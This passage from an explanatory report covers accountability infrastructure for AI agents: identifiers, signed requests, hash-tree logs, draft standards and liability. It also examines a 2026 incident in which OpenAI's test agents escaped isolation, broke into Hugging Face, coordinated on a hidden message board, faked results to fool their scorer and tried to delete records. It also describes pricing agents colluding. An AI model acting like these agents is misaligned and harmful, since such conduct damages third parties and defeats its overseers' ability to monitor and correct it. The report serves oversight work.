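| Wednesday | £72 | £72 | £70 (agent down) |
| Thursday | £69 | £72 | £70 |
| Friday | £69 | £72 | £72 |
| Saturday | £72 | £72 | £72 |

In A's log, Thursday's cut looks like ordinary competition with a cheaper rival, and Saturday's increase looks like the end of a short discount. In the joined record, A undercuts C the day after C fails to follow a price increase, and puts its price back up the day after C does follow. Cartels discipline their members in much the same way. One such week could be a coincidence, so the investigator would have to look for others, or read the reasoning A's agent wrote on Thursday, if the deployer kept it.

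A's steady bookings look like strong demand in its own log, but the joined record suggests another explanation. Customers may have kept booking with A because, by each Wednesday, they had nowhere cheaper to go.

Anybody could plot the price rise from the firms' websites, and a monitor that tracked correlated prices across all three deployers would flag it. But prices also move together when fuel or insurance becomes more expensive for everyone. The joined logs help to show whether shared costs explain the rise, because they record what each agent had just read when it changed its price.

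The joined record would be hard to obtain. If the deployers deleted their logs after four weeks, the records from week 6 would be gone by the end of week 10. The deployers would also need matching clocks and formats, which the SEC didn't have after the flash crash. If they pooled their customers' pricing records among themselves, they would run the risk of collusion that Critch and Krueger raised, so it would be better for a competition authority to join the logs. But the authority might find that no law covers agents that never agreed on anything. Chan and colleagues recognise that new forms of collusion could require new rules and investigative powers.

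Something similar may already have happened without modern AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, includes a case study of algorithmic collusion in the German retail petrol market. The report classifies failures between systems as miscoordination, conflict or collusion, and lists factors that contribute to them, such as unequal information, selection pressures and unstable feedback. This helps overseers know what to look for once they have joined the logs. For example, a monitor built to detect conflict would miss the van-hire agents, because their failure is collusion.

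### Agents that users run themselves

A user who downloads a model and runs an agent on their own or rented computers has no deployer to attach an identifier or keep a log. Users can also combine parts from several deployers, none of which sees enough of the resulting agent to think it worth monitoring. Chan and colleagues suggest that two other kinds of company could help.

Compute providers could look for customers who run agents on a large scale and ask them to prove that they use identifiers or keep logs. Large fleets of agents are easy to notice because they need a lot of processors, but providers would not easily notice a single agent on a laptop or a fleet running on its owner's own machines.

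Tool providers could refuse agents that don't carry an identifier. For example, a bank might accept requests only from agents run by deployers it trusts. An agent could get around this by using the bank's ordinary website as a person would. The bank could respond with CAPTCHAs, puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, but agents are likely to get better at these. It could also ask for proof of identity, but agents might forge documents or steal real ones.

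Chan and colleagues expect many users to choose the official interface for agents because it is faster and more convenient. That is plausible for a freight company, but a fraudster would put up with the slower route, so this incentive works best on the people who cause the least concern.

### Who might misuse the records

As people hand over more of their shopping, correspondence and finances to agents, information about an agent reveals more about its user. Agents may be easier to watch than people because much of their activity passes through a deployer. A government or a deployer could use this access for surveillance, which Chan and colleagues treat as a serious danger. Some deployers already attract business customers by promising not to log their data or train on it, and an agent's logs may count as personal data under European data protection law. Requiring detailed logs could conflict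 with both the promises and the law.

Their main reply is to collect data in proportion to the risk and to grade access to it. An overseer might get only totals, individual records without names, or records that identify people. It might see every record, only those that match an approved search, or a few for which it has shown a compelling need. In the van-hire case, a competition authority could start with weekly average prices and ask for the full logs only if costs didn't explain the rise. An independent adjudicator could approve requests that name a user. The CFTC already grades its demands this way, collecting identifying information on traders above a certain size.

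Chan and colleagues also suggest data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. Both ideas restrict who reads a log, but someone still has to store it. Thieves could steal it, and a later government could loosen the rules. Real-time monitoring carries less of this risk but leaves investigators with less evidence.

The measures could also give a few companies more power. A handful of firms dominate cloud computing, so asking them to watch their customers could mean that they watch much of society. Some might fail to store the resulting data securely. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to choose among those deployers, even if the deployers logged too much, gave in to improper government demands or didn't support the user's language. More people would then depend on the same few companies, and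 a failure at one would affect more of the economy.

Voluntary standards might reduce this danger by letting companies find out where the measures are worthwhile before any legislature requires them. They wouldn't reveal much about malicious users, who could ignore them. Chan and colleagues also propose helping people who run their own agents get identifiers without going through a large deployer. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates to websites and has done much to spread encrypted web connections. A certificate shows who controls a website's address but not whether the owner is honest, and a free agent identifier would have the same limitation.

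Regulators could also narrow the requirement by asking for identifiers only on high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, or only from businesses above a certain size. Alternatively, they could leave services open to agents without identifiers and take compliance into account when deciding who is liable for harm. American health regulators do something similar when they reduce fines for organisations that followed recognised practices. Using liability this way would keep the market open, but it depends on somebody being able to find the user afterwards.

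### From marking an agent to finding its owner

Several later works develop these ideas but don't independently support them. Alan Chan led the visibility paper and two of the later works, and Hammond and the legal scholar Noam Kolt also helped write the visibility paper.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an ID to each "instance", roughly one user's session with an AI system. The same model can behave very differently from one session to another because of the user's instructions, a hijacking or a malfunction. The ID could also link an agent to any agents it creates and to the agent that created it.

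The paper illustrates this with scam phone calls. A user's agent creates sub-agents on several deployers' services, and each sub-agent calls victims through a telephone company, which stores the sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. After victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user, getting a warrant for the deployers' logs if necessary. Unlike the simpler scam example, this one covers the case where the deployer that the police find first isn't the one whose customer planned the fraud. But according to the paper, the police might also be able to find the user by tracing internet addresses, so IDs might only save them time.

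An ID is useful only if it is genuine. Attackers could alter one in transit, invent one in a deployer's name, or attach a real one to a different agent. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that existing encryption and digital signatures could prevent much of this, but warns that a flawed system could lead to false accusations against users. IDs therefore shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation. A genuine ID can also contain outdated facts. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system.

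The paper also describes a privacy risk similar to web tracking. Businesses could recognise the same long-running agent on different sites, learn its user's preferences and try to influence what it buys. The paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. Services should still admit agents without IDs, though they could limit how often those agents make requests, which is milder than the refusals the earlier paper considered.

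Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish identifying which agent acted from identifying the person or company behind it. They use the term "identity binding" for the link between the two, and compare it to a car's number plate, which other road users can see without learning the driver's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity of the person or company and release it when there was good reason, as internet service providers do in criminal investigations.

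They also propose certificates for an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive information, but acknowledge that certification can fail badly. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. One analysis they cite found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from the seal. A certificate on an agent card could mislead people in the same way.

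*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tests a way of finding an agent's owner without registering every agent beforehand. Investigators place distinctive content, called a "canary", where the agent will process it. The AI company whose model runs the agent can then search its systems for the canary and find the account. A lexical canary is a particular string of words, which someone trying to avoid detection could filter out. A semantic canary is recognized by its meaning, so it survives paraphrasing, and trying to remove it makes the agent worse at its task.

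In trials with real agents, lexical canaries achieved near-perfect detection when nobody was trying to evade them, and semantic canaries remained effective under attack. The researchers also report that companies could run the search on a large scale. These results come from the method's developers, but they make tracing look more practical than it did in 2024, since most agents wouldn't have to reveal anything until somebody had reason to look for them. The method still needs an AI company that is able and willing to search its traffic. It also seems to work only while the agent is active, so it would do little for a victim who reports a scam after the agent has stopped running.

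### Agent profiles and data in escrow

In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies met to design an identity system for agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) described the result in AI Frontiers, a publication of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. It would work as follows:

1. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to its principal, the person or company it acts for.
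2. The agent receives a pseudonymous identifier that doesn't reveal who the principal is.
3. Anyone dealing with the agent can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile.
4. A neutral third party holds sensitive data in escrow and discloses it, wholly or partly, only through due process of law after the agent has caused harm.

The profile resembles the 2024 agent card. It would normally list the agent's components and tests, its principal, its permissions and who granted them. The main addition is the escrow, which partly answers the privacy objection because neither the deployer nor the other party to a deal can open the file on its own. But the neutral party would hold a record linking agents to people, and would need excellent security.

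Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu call the identifiers "pairwise". In existing login systems, a pairwise identifier is different for each service, which makes it hard for services to combine their records to track a user. If the agent identifiers work the same way, they would reduce the tracking that *IDs for AI Systems* warned about. They would also make logs harder to join, because the same agent would have a different identifier in each service's records. The registry would have to help match these identifiers, so an investigator might need its cooperation before starting.

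The designers believe that industry could begin with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body. Checks would be optional and probably stricter for riskier deals, such as renting AI chips or opening a bank account. The designers also want the system to keep track of agents that split, copy themselves or merge, and to work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. The article doesn't explain how to meet this demanding requirement.

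The same article proposes "model deployment cards", which AI companies could publish every quarter to report how their models behave in use, including attempts by agents to escape or collude. Developers already have most of the data. But a company can report only the collusion it has noticed, so none of the deployers in the van-hire case would have reported any.

### What the people harmed can do

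Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, questions how far monitoring can go. Agents may work faster and on a larger scale than people can supervise, and some of their decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even afterwards. Other AI agents could act as monitors, but they could fail in the same ways, exposing everyone who relied on them. Kolt sees one advantage over human employees, which is that developers can design AI agents to record their own activities in detail. He also notes that monitoring identifies problems but doesn't by itself penalise or prevent them.

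Kolt therefore combines visibility with liability. Responsibility for an agent may be spread over the companies that designed its parts, the deployer and the user, each of which can blame the others or the agent's autonomy. Under the ordinary law of agency, a principal's liability depends partly on how closely it controls its agent, so an operator might escape liability by supervising less. He suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Test results and logs would help a court answer the first question, so companies that expect to be sued have a reason to keep fewer records unless the law requires them.

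The common law generally lets a human agent appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, and Kolt thinks a similar rule might suit AI agents. He leaves open whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the user who started the work. If it reports only to the agent, the user may be unable to answer for what happened.

Kolt also objects to treating alignment as one agent serving one person, which he calls "single-single" alignment. The phrase closely resembles Critch and Krueger's "single/single delegation", but he cites Allan Dafoe and colleagues' work on cooperative AI in that passage, so the wording alone doesn't show that he took it from ARCHES.

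Chan and colleagues accept that visibility isn't enough, because even with a comprehensive understanding of what agents do, the people they harm may have no power to intervene. They recommend further work on public influence over AI, policies that can change companies' behaviour, and defences against harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* partly addresses this by proposing incident reporting, separate channels that a service could close to agents while people keep their access, and "rollbacks" that cancel or undo an agent's actions. A company can benefit from rollbacks on its own, whereas an ID is useful only if others recognise it.

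A rollback might recover the freight company's money if the bank acted before the haulier spent it. It would be less useful to someone who hired a van in week 10 and paid £20 a day too much. That customer has no contract with any of the deployers and no right to see their logs. They would have to persuade a competition authority to take up the case.

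## Draft standards for signed agent identities and tamper-evident logs

A bank can use an agent's identifier only if it knows the identifier's format and how to check it. Companies usually settle these details through technical standards. Many of the internet's standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers. In 2026 several engineers submitted proposals for agent identities and logs to the IETF as Internet-Drafts.

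Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft. An individual's draft carries no IETF endorsement, expires after six months unless the author updates it, and may never become a standard. Some authors sell related services. Christopher Drake proposes a worldwide registry of agents and runs 1id.com, which already enrols them. Under his proposal, companies like his could charge for memorable names.

### Signing a request

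A digital signature depends on a pair of matching keys. The agent signs with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't feasibly forge one. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, describes how an agent could sign each web request. If the freight agent in Buffalo asked its bank to pay a haulier $5,000, the process would go roughly like this:

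1. The agent computes a hash of the payment instruction. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing one digit of the amount produces a completely different one.
2. It combines the hash with the type of request, the full web address, its credential, the time and a new random number.
3. It signs the combination with its private key and sends everything to the bank.
4. The bank recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It refuses the request if anything has changed, if the signature is more than about a minute old, or if it has seen the random number before.

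Somebody who intercepts the request can't raise the amount or send the same request again. But if the agent makes 40 payments in one night, each has its own valid signature, so the signatures give the bank no reason to stop any of them. Drake acknowledges that malware on the agent's machine could also sign requests with the key, even if it can't copy the key.

### From a key to a company

A signature shows only that the sender controls a particular private key. To learn whose key it is, the bank needs a credential, which is a statement linking the public key to an identity, signed by an issuer the bank trusts. An issuer that had checked the freight company's papers could certify that the company runs the agent with that key. The bank would check the issuer's signature on the credential, then use the public key inside it to check the agent's signature on the request.

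In Drake's scheme, competing companies called registrars issue the credentials. Each credential identifies the agent, its public key and the service it is requesting, and Drake suggests that it expire after about five minutes. Before accepting a credential, the bank must check with the central registry which registrar currently serves that agent. Otherwise any registrar could issue credentials for another registrar's agents.

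However, the credential doesn't have to name the freight company. Drake keeps operators' contact details out of the central record, partly for privacy. A registrar may collect them, and a third party may certify who the operator is, but an agent can also register without any human operator. The bank could therefore be sure it was dealing with the same agent as last month without knowing whom to sue.

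*Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026) starts with the missing information about which human authorised the agent and the limits of its authority. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Parecki, 2026) proposes applying existing login and access standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Companies would probably find this second draft easier to adopt because they already use many of the standards. It has authors at OpenAI and the identity company Okta.

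### Withdrawing a credential

The owner of a stolen key needs to revoke it. Short-lived credentials help because the thief has to keep renewing them, but one issued just before the revocation can still work until it expires. In five minutes, a thief making one $5,000 payment a second could send $1.5 million. Drake therefore suggests that services handling important requests check with the issuer or demand fresh proof from the agent.

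In Drake's registry, only someone with a working key for an agent can disable one of its keys or retire its identity. The registry has no "Administrative Identity Kill Switch", as he calls it. If a thief takes the only device that holds the key, the owner can't use the registry to shut the thief out. A regulator who finds the agent running a scam can't disable its keys or retire its identity either. The body that accredits registrars could suspend the agent's registrar, but this would cut off every agent the registrar serves, and the scam agent could move to another registrar.

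Drake designed the system this way so that no official or company could erase an agent's history and nobody could seize an identity by pretending to have lost a device. Banks and other services can still refuse the agent, but a regulator would have to persuade each service separately or find the operator, which is a serious weakness for oversight.

### How a hash tree exposes changes

A company that keeps its own log could delete an embarrassing entry and sign what remains. Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for website certificates, uses a hash tree, or Merkle tree, to make such changes detectable.

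For example, in a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB and CD. Hashing AB and CD together gives a single root, which changes if any entry changes. The operator signs and publishes the root with the number of entries.

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that C is present, the operator supplies D's hash and AB. An outsider hashes C, combines that hash with D's to get CD, combines CD with AB, and compares the result with the signed root. The outsider doesn't need to see the other entries.

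Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. If the average entry were one kilobyte, the whole log would be about a gigabyte.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
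| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 960 bytes |

A **consistency proof** shows that a longer log still contains the earlier entries unchanged. Suppose the operator adds entries E and F. The new root is the hash of the old root and EF, so someone who kept the old root needs only EF to check the new one. If the operator had altered B since the old root was saved, hashing the old root with EF would no longer produce the new root. But someone who first sees the log after the alteration has no old root to compare, so they can't detect the change.

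A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, showing the bank a log that includes a payment and showing a court a log that omits it. Each log would pass its own checks. The bank and the court would detect the fraud only if they compared roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator misbehaved. Witnesses can make this comparison routine. A witness checks that each new root extends the last one it saw, adds its own signature, and publishes the result where the operator can't change it.

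### Who keeps the records

Drake proposes a central register of identities. Hood's *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (2026) proposes AGTP-LOG, a hash-tree log for each platform that issues agent identities. *The Agent Record* (2026), credited only to "Maintainer", describes a separate hash-tree log for each agent.

| | Agent Identity Registry System | AGTP-LOG | Agent Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | One central registry, served by competing registrars | The platform that issued the agent's identity | A registry that outsiders don't have to trust |
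| Who signs | Agents sign requests; registrars sign credentials | The platform signs both entries and roots | Agents sign with their own keys; the registry signs roots |
| Who witnesses | Nobody | Nobody yet; Hood leaves this to a later version | Parties independent of the registry |
| What it records | Identifiers, keys and the current registrar | An agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation | An agent's keys, its history and hashes of its stored memory |
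| What it leaves out | The operator's contact details and the agent's actions | By default, the agent's actions; also links between platforms | Anything the agent doesn't submit, and whether entries are true |

Hood, who works at the company Nomotic, emphasises that agents can't rewrite their own histories because they never hold the key that signs the log. But the platform signs the entries, runs the log and decides what goes in. Hood admits that a compromised platform could invent agents, leave out real ones, backdate entries or keep two versions of the log. Witnesses would help with the last problem, so postponing them leaves a large gap. An investigator could learn from the log that the Buffalo agent existed and that nobody had suspended it, but would probably find none of the 40 payments.

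AGTP-LOG also appears to contain a circular step that would prevent anyone from building the log exactly as Hood describes it. The log entry for a new agent has to include the agent's identifier. The platform computes that identifier from a document containing the log's receipt for the entry, but the log can't issue the receipt until it has the entry. Leaving the receipt out of the calculation would fix this.

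The Agent Record gives outsiders more to check. Its registry signs a new root every five minutes, and witnesses countersign it. When the registry accepts an entry, it should return a signed receipt, which the agent can publish as evidence if the entry never appears in the log. Verification software may report a log as "witnessed" only if an independent witness has signed its root. The record must also identify who holds each key, because a signature is weak evidence of an agent's independence if the company running the agent holds the key.

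If an agent recorded a hash of its stored memory before it stopped, and a second agent started later and loaded memory with the same hash, an investigator would have good evidence that the second was continuing the first's work. According to *The Agent Record*, one registry already runs the system for more than 600 agents, though this figure comes from the project itself.

None of the three drafts cites ARCHES or Chan and colleagues' visibility paper. Drake models his registry on the domain name system, while AGTP-LOG and the Agent Record build on Certificate Transparency.

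### How the registry draft changed

Drake has revised his plan substantially. He aimed the April version at the Standards Track, the IETF's route to a formal internet standard. It allowed several organisations to run registries, and any organisation with a domain name to register its own agents. By 29 April he had reclassified the draft as experimental. The 23 May version still had several registries, but the 27 October version has a single registry for all agents.

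Drake gives a practical reason for this change. The highest-rated identities depend on security hardware, such as the chip in a computer that stores keys, and each device may support only one identity. Someone who wants 1,000 highly rated agents would therefore need 1,000 devices. With competing registries, the same chip could get an identity from each. A single registry prevents this but concentrates control. Drake proposes a governing body that could use backup records to replace the registry's operator, but nobody has set it up yet.

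The October version also claims less. In April, Drake called hardware the one property "no software can fake" and said services could check agents' identities with no custom code. He now claims one device per identity at only two of his five levels of assurance, and requires services to check proof of the agent's key each time the agent uses a credential. He also admits that a dishonest registrar could pass off software keys as hardware keys and that the central registry couldn't detect this by itself.

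These revisions make the proposal more credible, but much of it is unfinished. In Drake's demonstration registry, the only agent-identity commands that work are the ones that create identities and check for duplicates. He has tested the newest procedure for checking security chips on only four chips.

### NIST and the Singapore Consensus

*NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, a trade analysis from NHI Mgmt Group, describes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as moving from experimentation to standardisation in agent identity. It identifies multi-step delegation as a particular difficulty, because existing access systems assume a stable chain of authority, which sub-agents started mid-task can disrupt. NIST generally can't force private companies to follow its standards, but federal agencies and their suppliers often do, so its choice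 of format could matter more than any individual's draft.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) has broader international support. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed as individuals, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It calls for research into ways of identifying agents so that others can trace their actions. It also calls for better monitoring of groups of agents, to detect coordinated misuse, and for adversarial tests of agents working together.

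A companion report on managing agents sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability and multi-agent stability. Casper and Mindermann note that some of the principles have established tools, while practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched. They describe the consensus as scientific, not as policy, so no company has to comply. It also isn't fully independent of the earlier work on visibility, because Alan Chan was a contributor.

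### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the haulier's agent records that it delivered load 417 at 6.10 a.m., and every signature and hash checks out. This shows that someone able to use the agent's key submitted the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If independent witnesses sign the roots every five minutes, it also shows roughly when the log received the statement. But the lorry may never have arrived. *The Agent Record* makes the same point about stored memory, where a matching hash shows that the content hasn't changed but not that it was true.

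The proofs also can't show that the log is complete. If an agent makes 40 payments and records 39, the log of 39 entries passes every test. An investigator would need another record, such as the bank's, to find the missing payment. A bank could reduce this problem by refusing to pay until the agent produced a receipt showing that the payment instruction was already in the log. The agent then couldn't make an unlogged payment through that bank.

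A credential may name a company that can't pay for the damage its agent causes. A shell company with $100 and no other assets a court could seize can produce a signature as valid as a large bank's. None of the three drafts requires an agent's operator to hold insurance or leave a deposit. A service could demand either before dealing with the agent, but someone would have to check that the money was available.

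### Following agents across companies

In a longer version of the Buffalo case, the freight agent has an identity in Drake's registry. It hires a haulier's agent, whose platform keeps one of Hood's logs. The haulier's agent asks a fuel company's agent to buy diesel. This third agent has an identity based on a domain name, as Courtney and Narajala propose in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*. The money goes to the wrong account, and an investigator tries to work backwards from the payment.

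Each company could identify the agent that contacted it, but the first identifier is a string of 20 consonants, the second a 256-bit hash and the third a domain name. Drake suggests that other naming systems could carry his identifiers, but their designers would have to agree. Hood's draft postpones the case where an agent from one platform acts through another. Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, says that companies generally lack a shared basis for delegation, revocation and auditing across organisations.

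Even a single registry wouldn't show that the freight agent's request led to the diesel payment. For that, the agents could pass along signed delegations:

1. The freight agent signs a statement that the haulier's agent may spend up to $5,000 on load 417.
2. The haulier's agent signs a narrower one, allowing the fuel company's agent to spend $600 on diesel for the same load, and attaches the first.
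3. The fuel company stores both with its record of the payment.

The investigator could then follow the signatures back to Buffalo. This requires a common format for delegations and a reliable way to look up each agent's public key. Competing registries could work if they agreed on both. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a shared format in which agents would publish their identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. Its authors work at Cloudflare and Amazon, whose services many websites already use, so their format might spread faster than a new registry. It would help with looking up keys, but the companies would still need to agree on a format for delegations.

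Passing on the full delegation also reveals to the fuel company who the haulier's customer is and how much that customer is willing to spend. The haulier could protect this information by attaching only a hash of the first delegation. The investigator would then need the original from the haulier, and could not trace the delegation any further if the haulier had deleted it or refused to hand it over.

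## The 2026 agent intrusions: who found out, when, and from which records

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, knew that AI agents had broken into its systems but not who was running them. OpenAI was running the agents and had their records, but its staff hadn't connected them with a break-in. The companies identified the source only when they shared information on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began.

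### A victim without a suspect

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant each one to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they instead broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, with the help of a language model that separates real threats from routine security data. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The first attempt failed because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the log, which was full of real attack commands, so the company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

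The log recorded which credentials the intruder had taken and which systems it had entered, but did not identify the model. The agents had used access tokens that belonged to ordinary Hugging Face users and were exposed on the internet, so tracing the account names would have led to people who had nothing to do with the attack. The agents had also sent requests through other companies' services. Hugging Face had no suspect when it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a 20 July entry in a public list of AI incidents, does not name an operator either.

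OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against* (Willison, 2026) puts this contact a day earlier. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept in an outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them.

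Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI concluded from these matches that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff |
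| 5 July | A second alert leads to evidence that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | The companies match credentials, a server name and a storage account | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
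| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | The public |

OpenAI moved quickly from 19 July onwards, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier missed or failed to act on several warnings. An internal team had noticed agents leaving one another messages around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying there was no need. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cyber tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board.

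### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws mainly on two kinds of record, both supplied by OpenAI.

| Record | Who held it | What it could show | What the investigators received |
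|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the intruder's actions | Hugging Face | What the agents did on its systems | Not one of their main sources |
| Transcripts | OpenAI | Each agent's actions and written reasoning | About 1,300 |
| Message board | OpenAI | What the agents told one another | About 1.2 million entries |
| Files in the storage account | An outside company; OpenAI preserved copies | Stolen credentials and attack files | Not one of their main sources |

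OpenAI planned a two-day visit for the investigators, who began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more from OpenAI while they were there. They received the full set of message-board entries late on the last day. On a second visit in August, they searched their transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three of those agents. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and could trace only a quarter of them.

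The transcripts had therefore covered a minority of the attack. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of intrusion, and the search evidently missed most of the agents involved. OpenAI then gave the investigators nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, and invited them back for a third visit. This openness greatly improved the report. Under the original plan, the only independent account would have rested on a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence.

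OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation. The questions did not cover how far the security breach extended, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where the report says so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

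OpenAI says it worked with the security company CrowdStrike to validate its findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so although the two reports agree on many points, neither group verified the other's.

### Counting messages and agents

The message board was in a shared service that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI's copy of the relevant part held about 20 million files and folders. The agents had begun their messages with "zz", which narrowed the search to 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, some of which the agents had split into thousands of pieces.

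After reassembling the pieces, Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They expected the unclassified entries to contain a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages, which would bring the combined total above 70,000.

The figure of roughly 1,200 agents appears to come from a text search of OpenAI's ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI searched for the board's location followed by "zz" and found 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model it was testing with reduced safeguards. The total was 1,196, out of tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. This search could also find an agent that read the board but never posted.

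To count the agents that joined the attack, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts. It flagged about 700 agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly meant to help, such as looking for exposed credentials online. The figure is therefore the number of agents that took some part, not the number that got inside.

To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the author of each. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, and a likely or certain author for another six. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it, partly because technical resets had erased records of some agent actions.

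### What stayed uncertain

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The SEC had the same problem putting records from different exchanges in order after the flash crash, but here it arose inside one company.

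The agents had also tampered with some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained results that an agent had faked while testing ways to fool the automated scorer. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but better fakes would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This seems inconsistent with the fake results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the company means different logs.

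Agents may also have deleted messages from the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but never saw an attempt succeed. However, on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents regained administrator control of the service that held it. The investigators had no transcripts from that day. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but can't rule it out.

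The material was far too much for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

Even with these records, the two reports explain the agents' motives differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and needed a way to fake success. Hugging Face had to judge from the intruder's behaviour, because only the developer had the written reasoning that could test such a judgment. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't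 trying to break things".

The investigators searched for attempts to alert a human and found none, although between three and six agents briefly considered it.

### Slower disclosures

Hugging Face found its intruder in days, but victims in other cases may have waited months. An AI agent accessed Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government was not told until 10 September. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A May test of Google's Gemini became public through the press, and confirmation came around 19 September.

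| Case | Delay | Who noticed first | Did the victim hear before the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days from break-in to learning the source; 10 until OpenAI told the public | Hugging Face | It announced the break-in itself, and learned the source a day before the public |
| Medicare portal | 84 days from access to telling the government | Apparently not the government | Unclear |
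| Anthropic's evaluations | About 90 to 120 days from the earliest breaches to disclosure | Unclear | Unclear |
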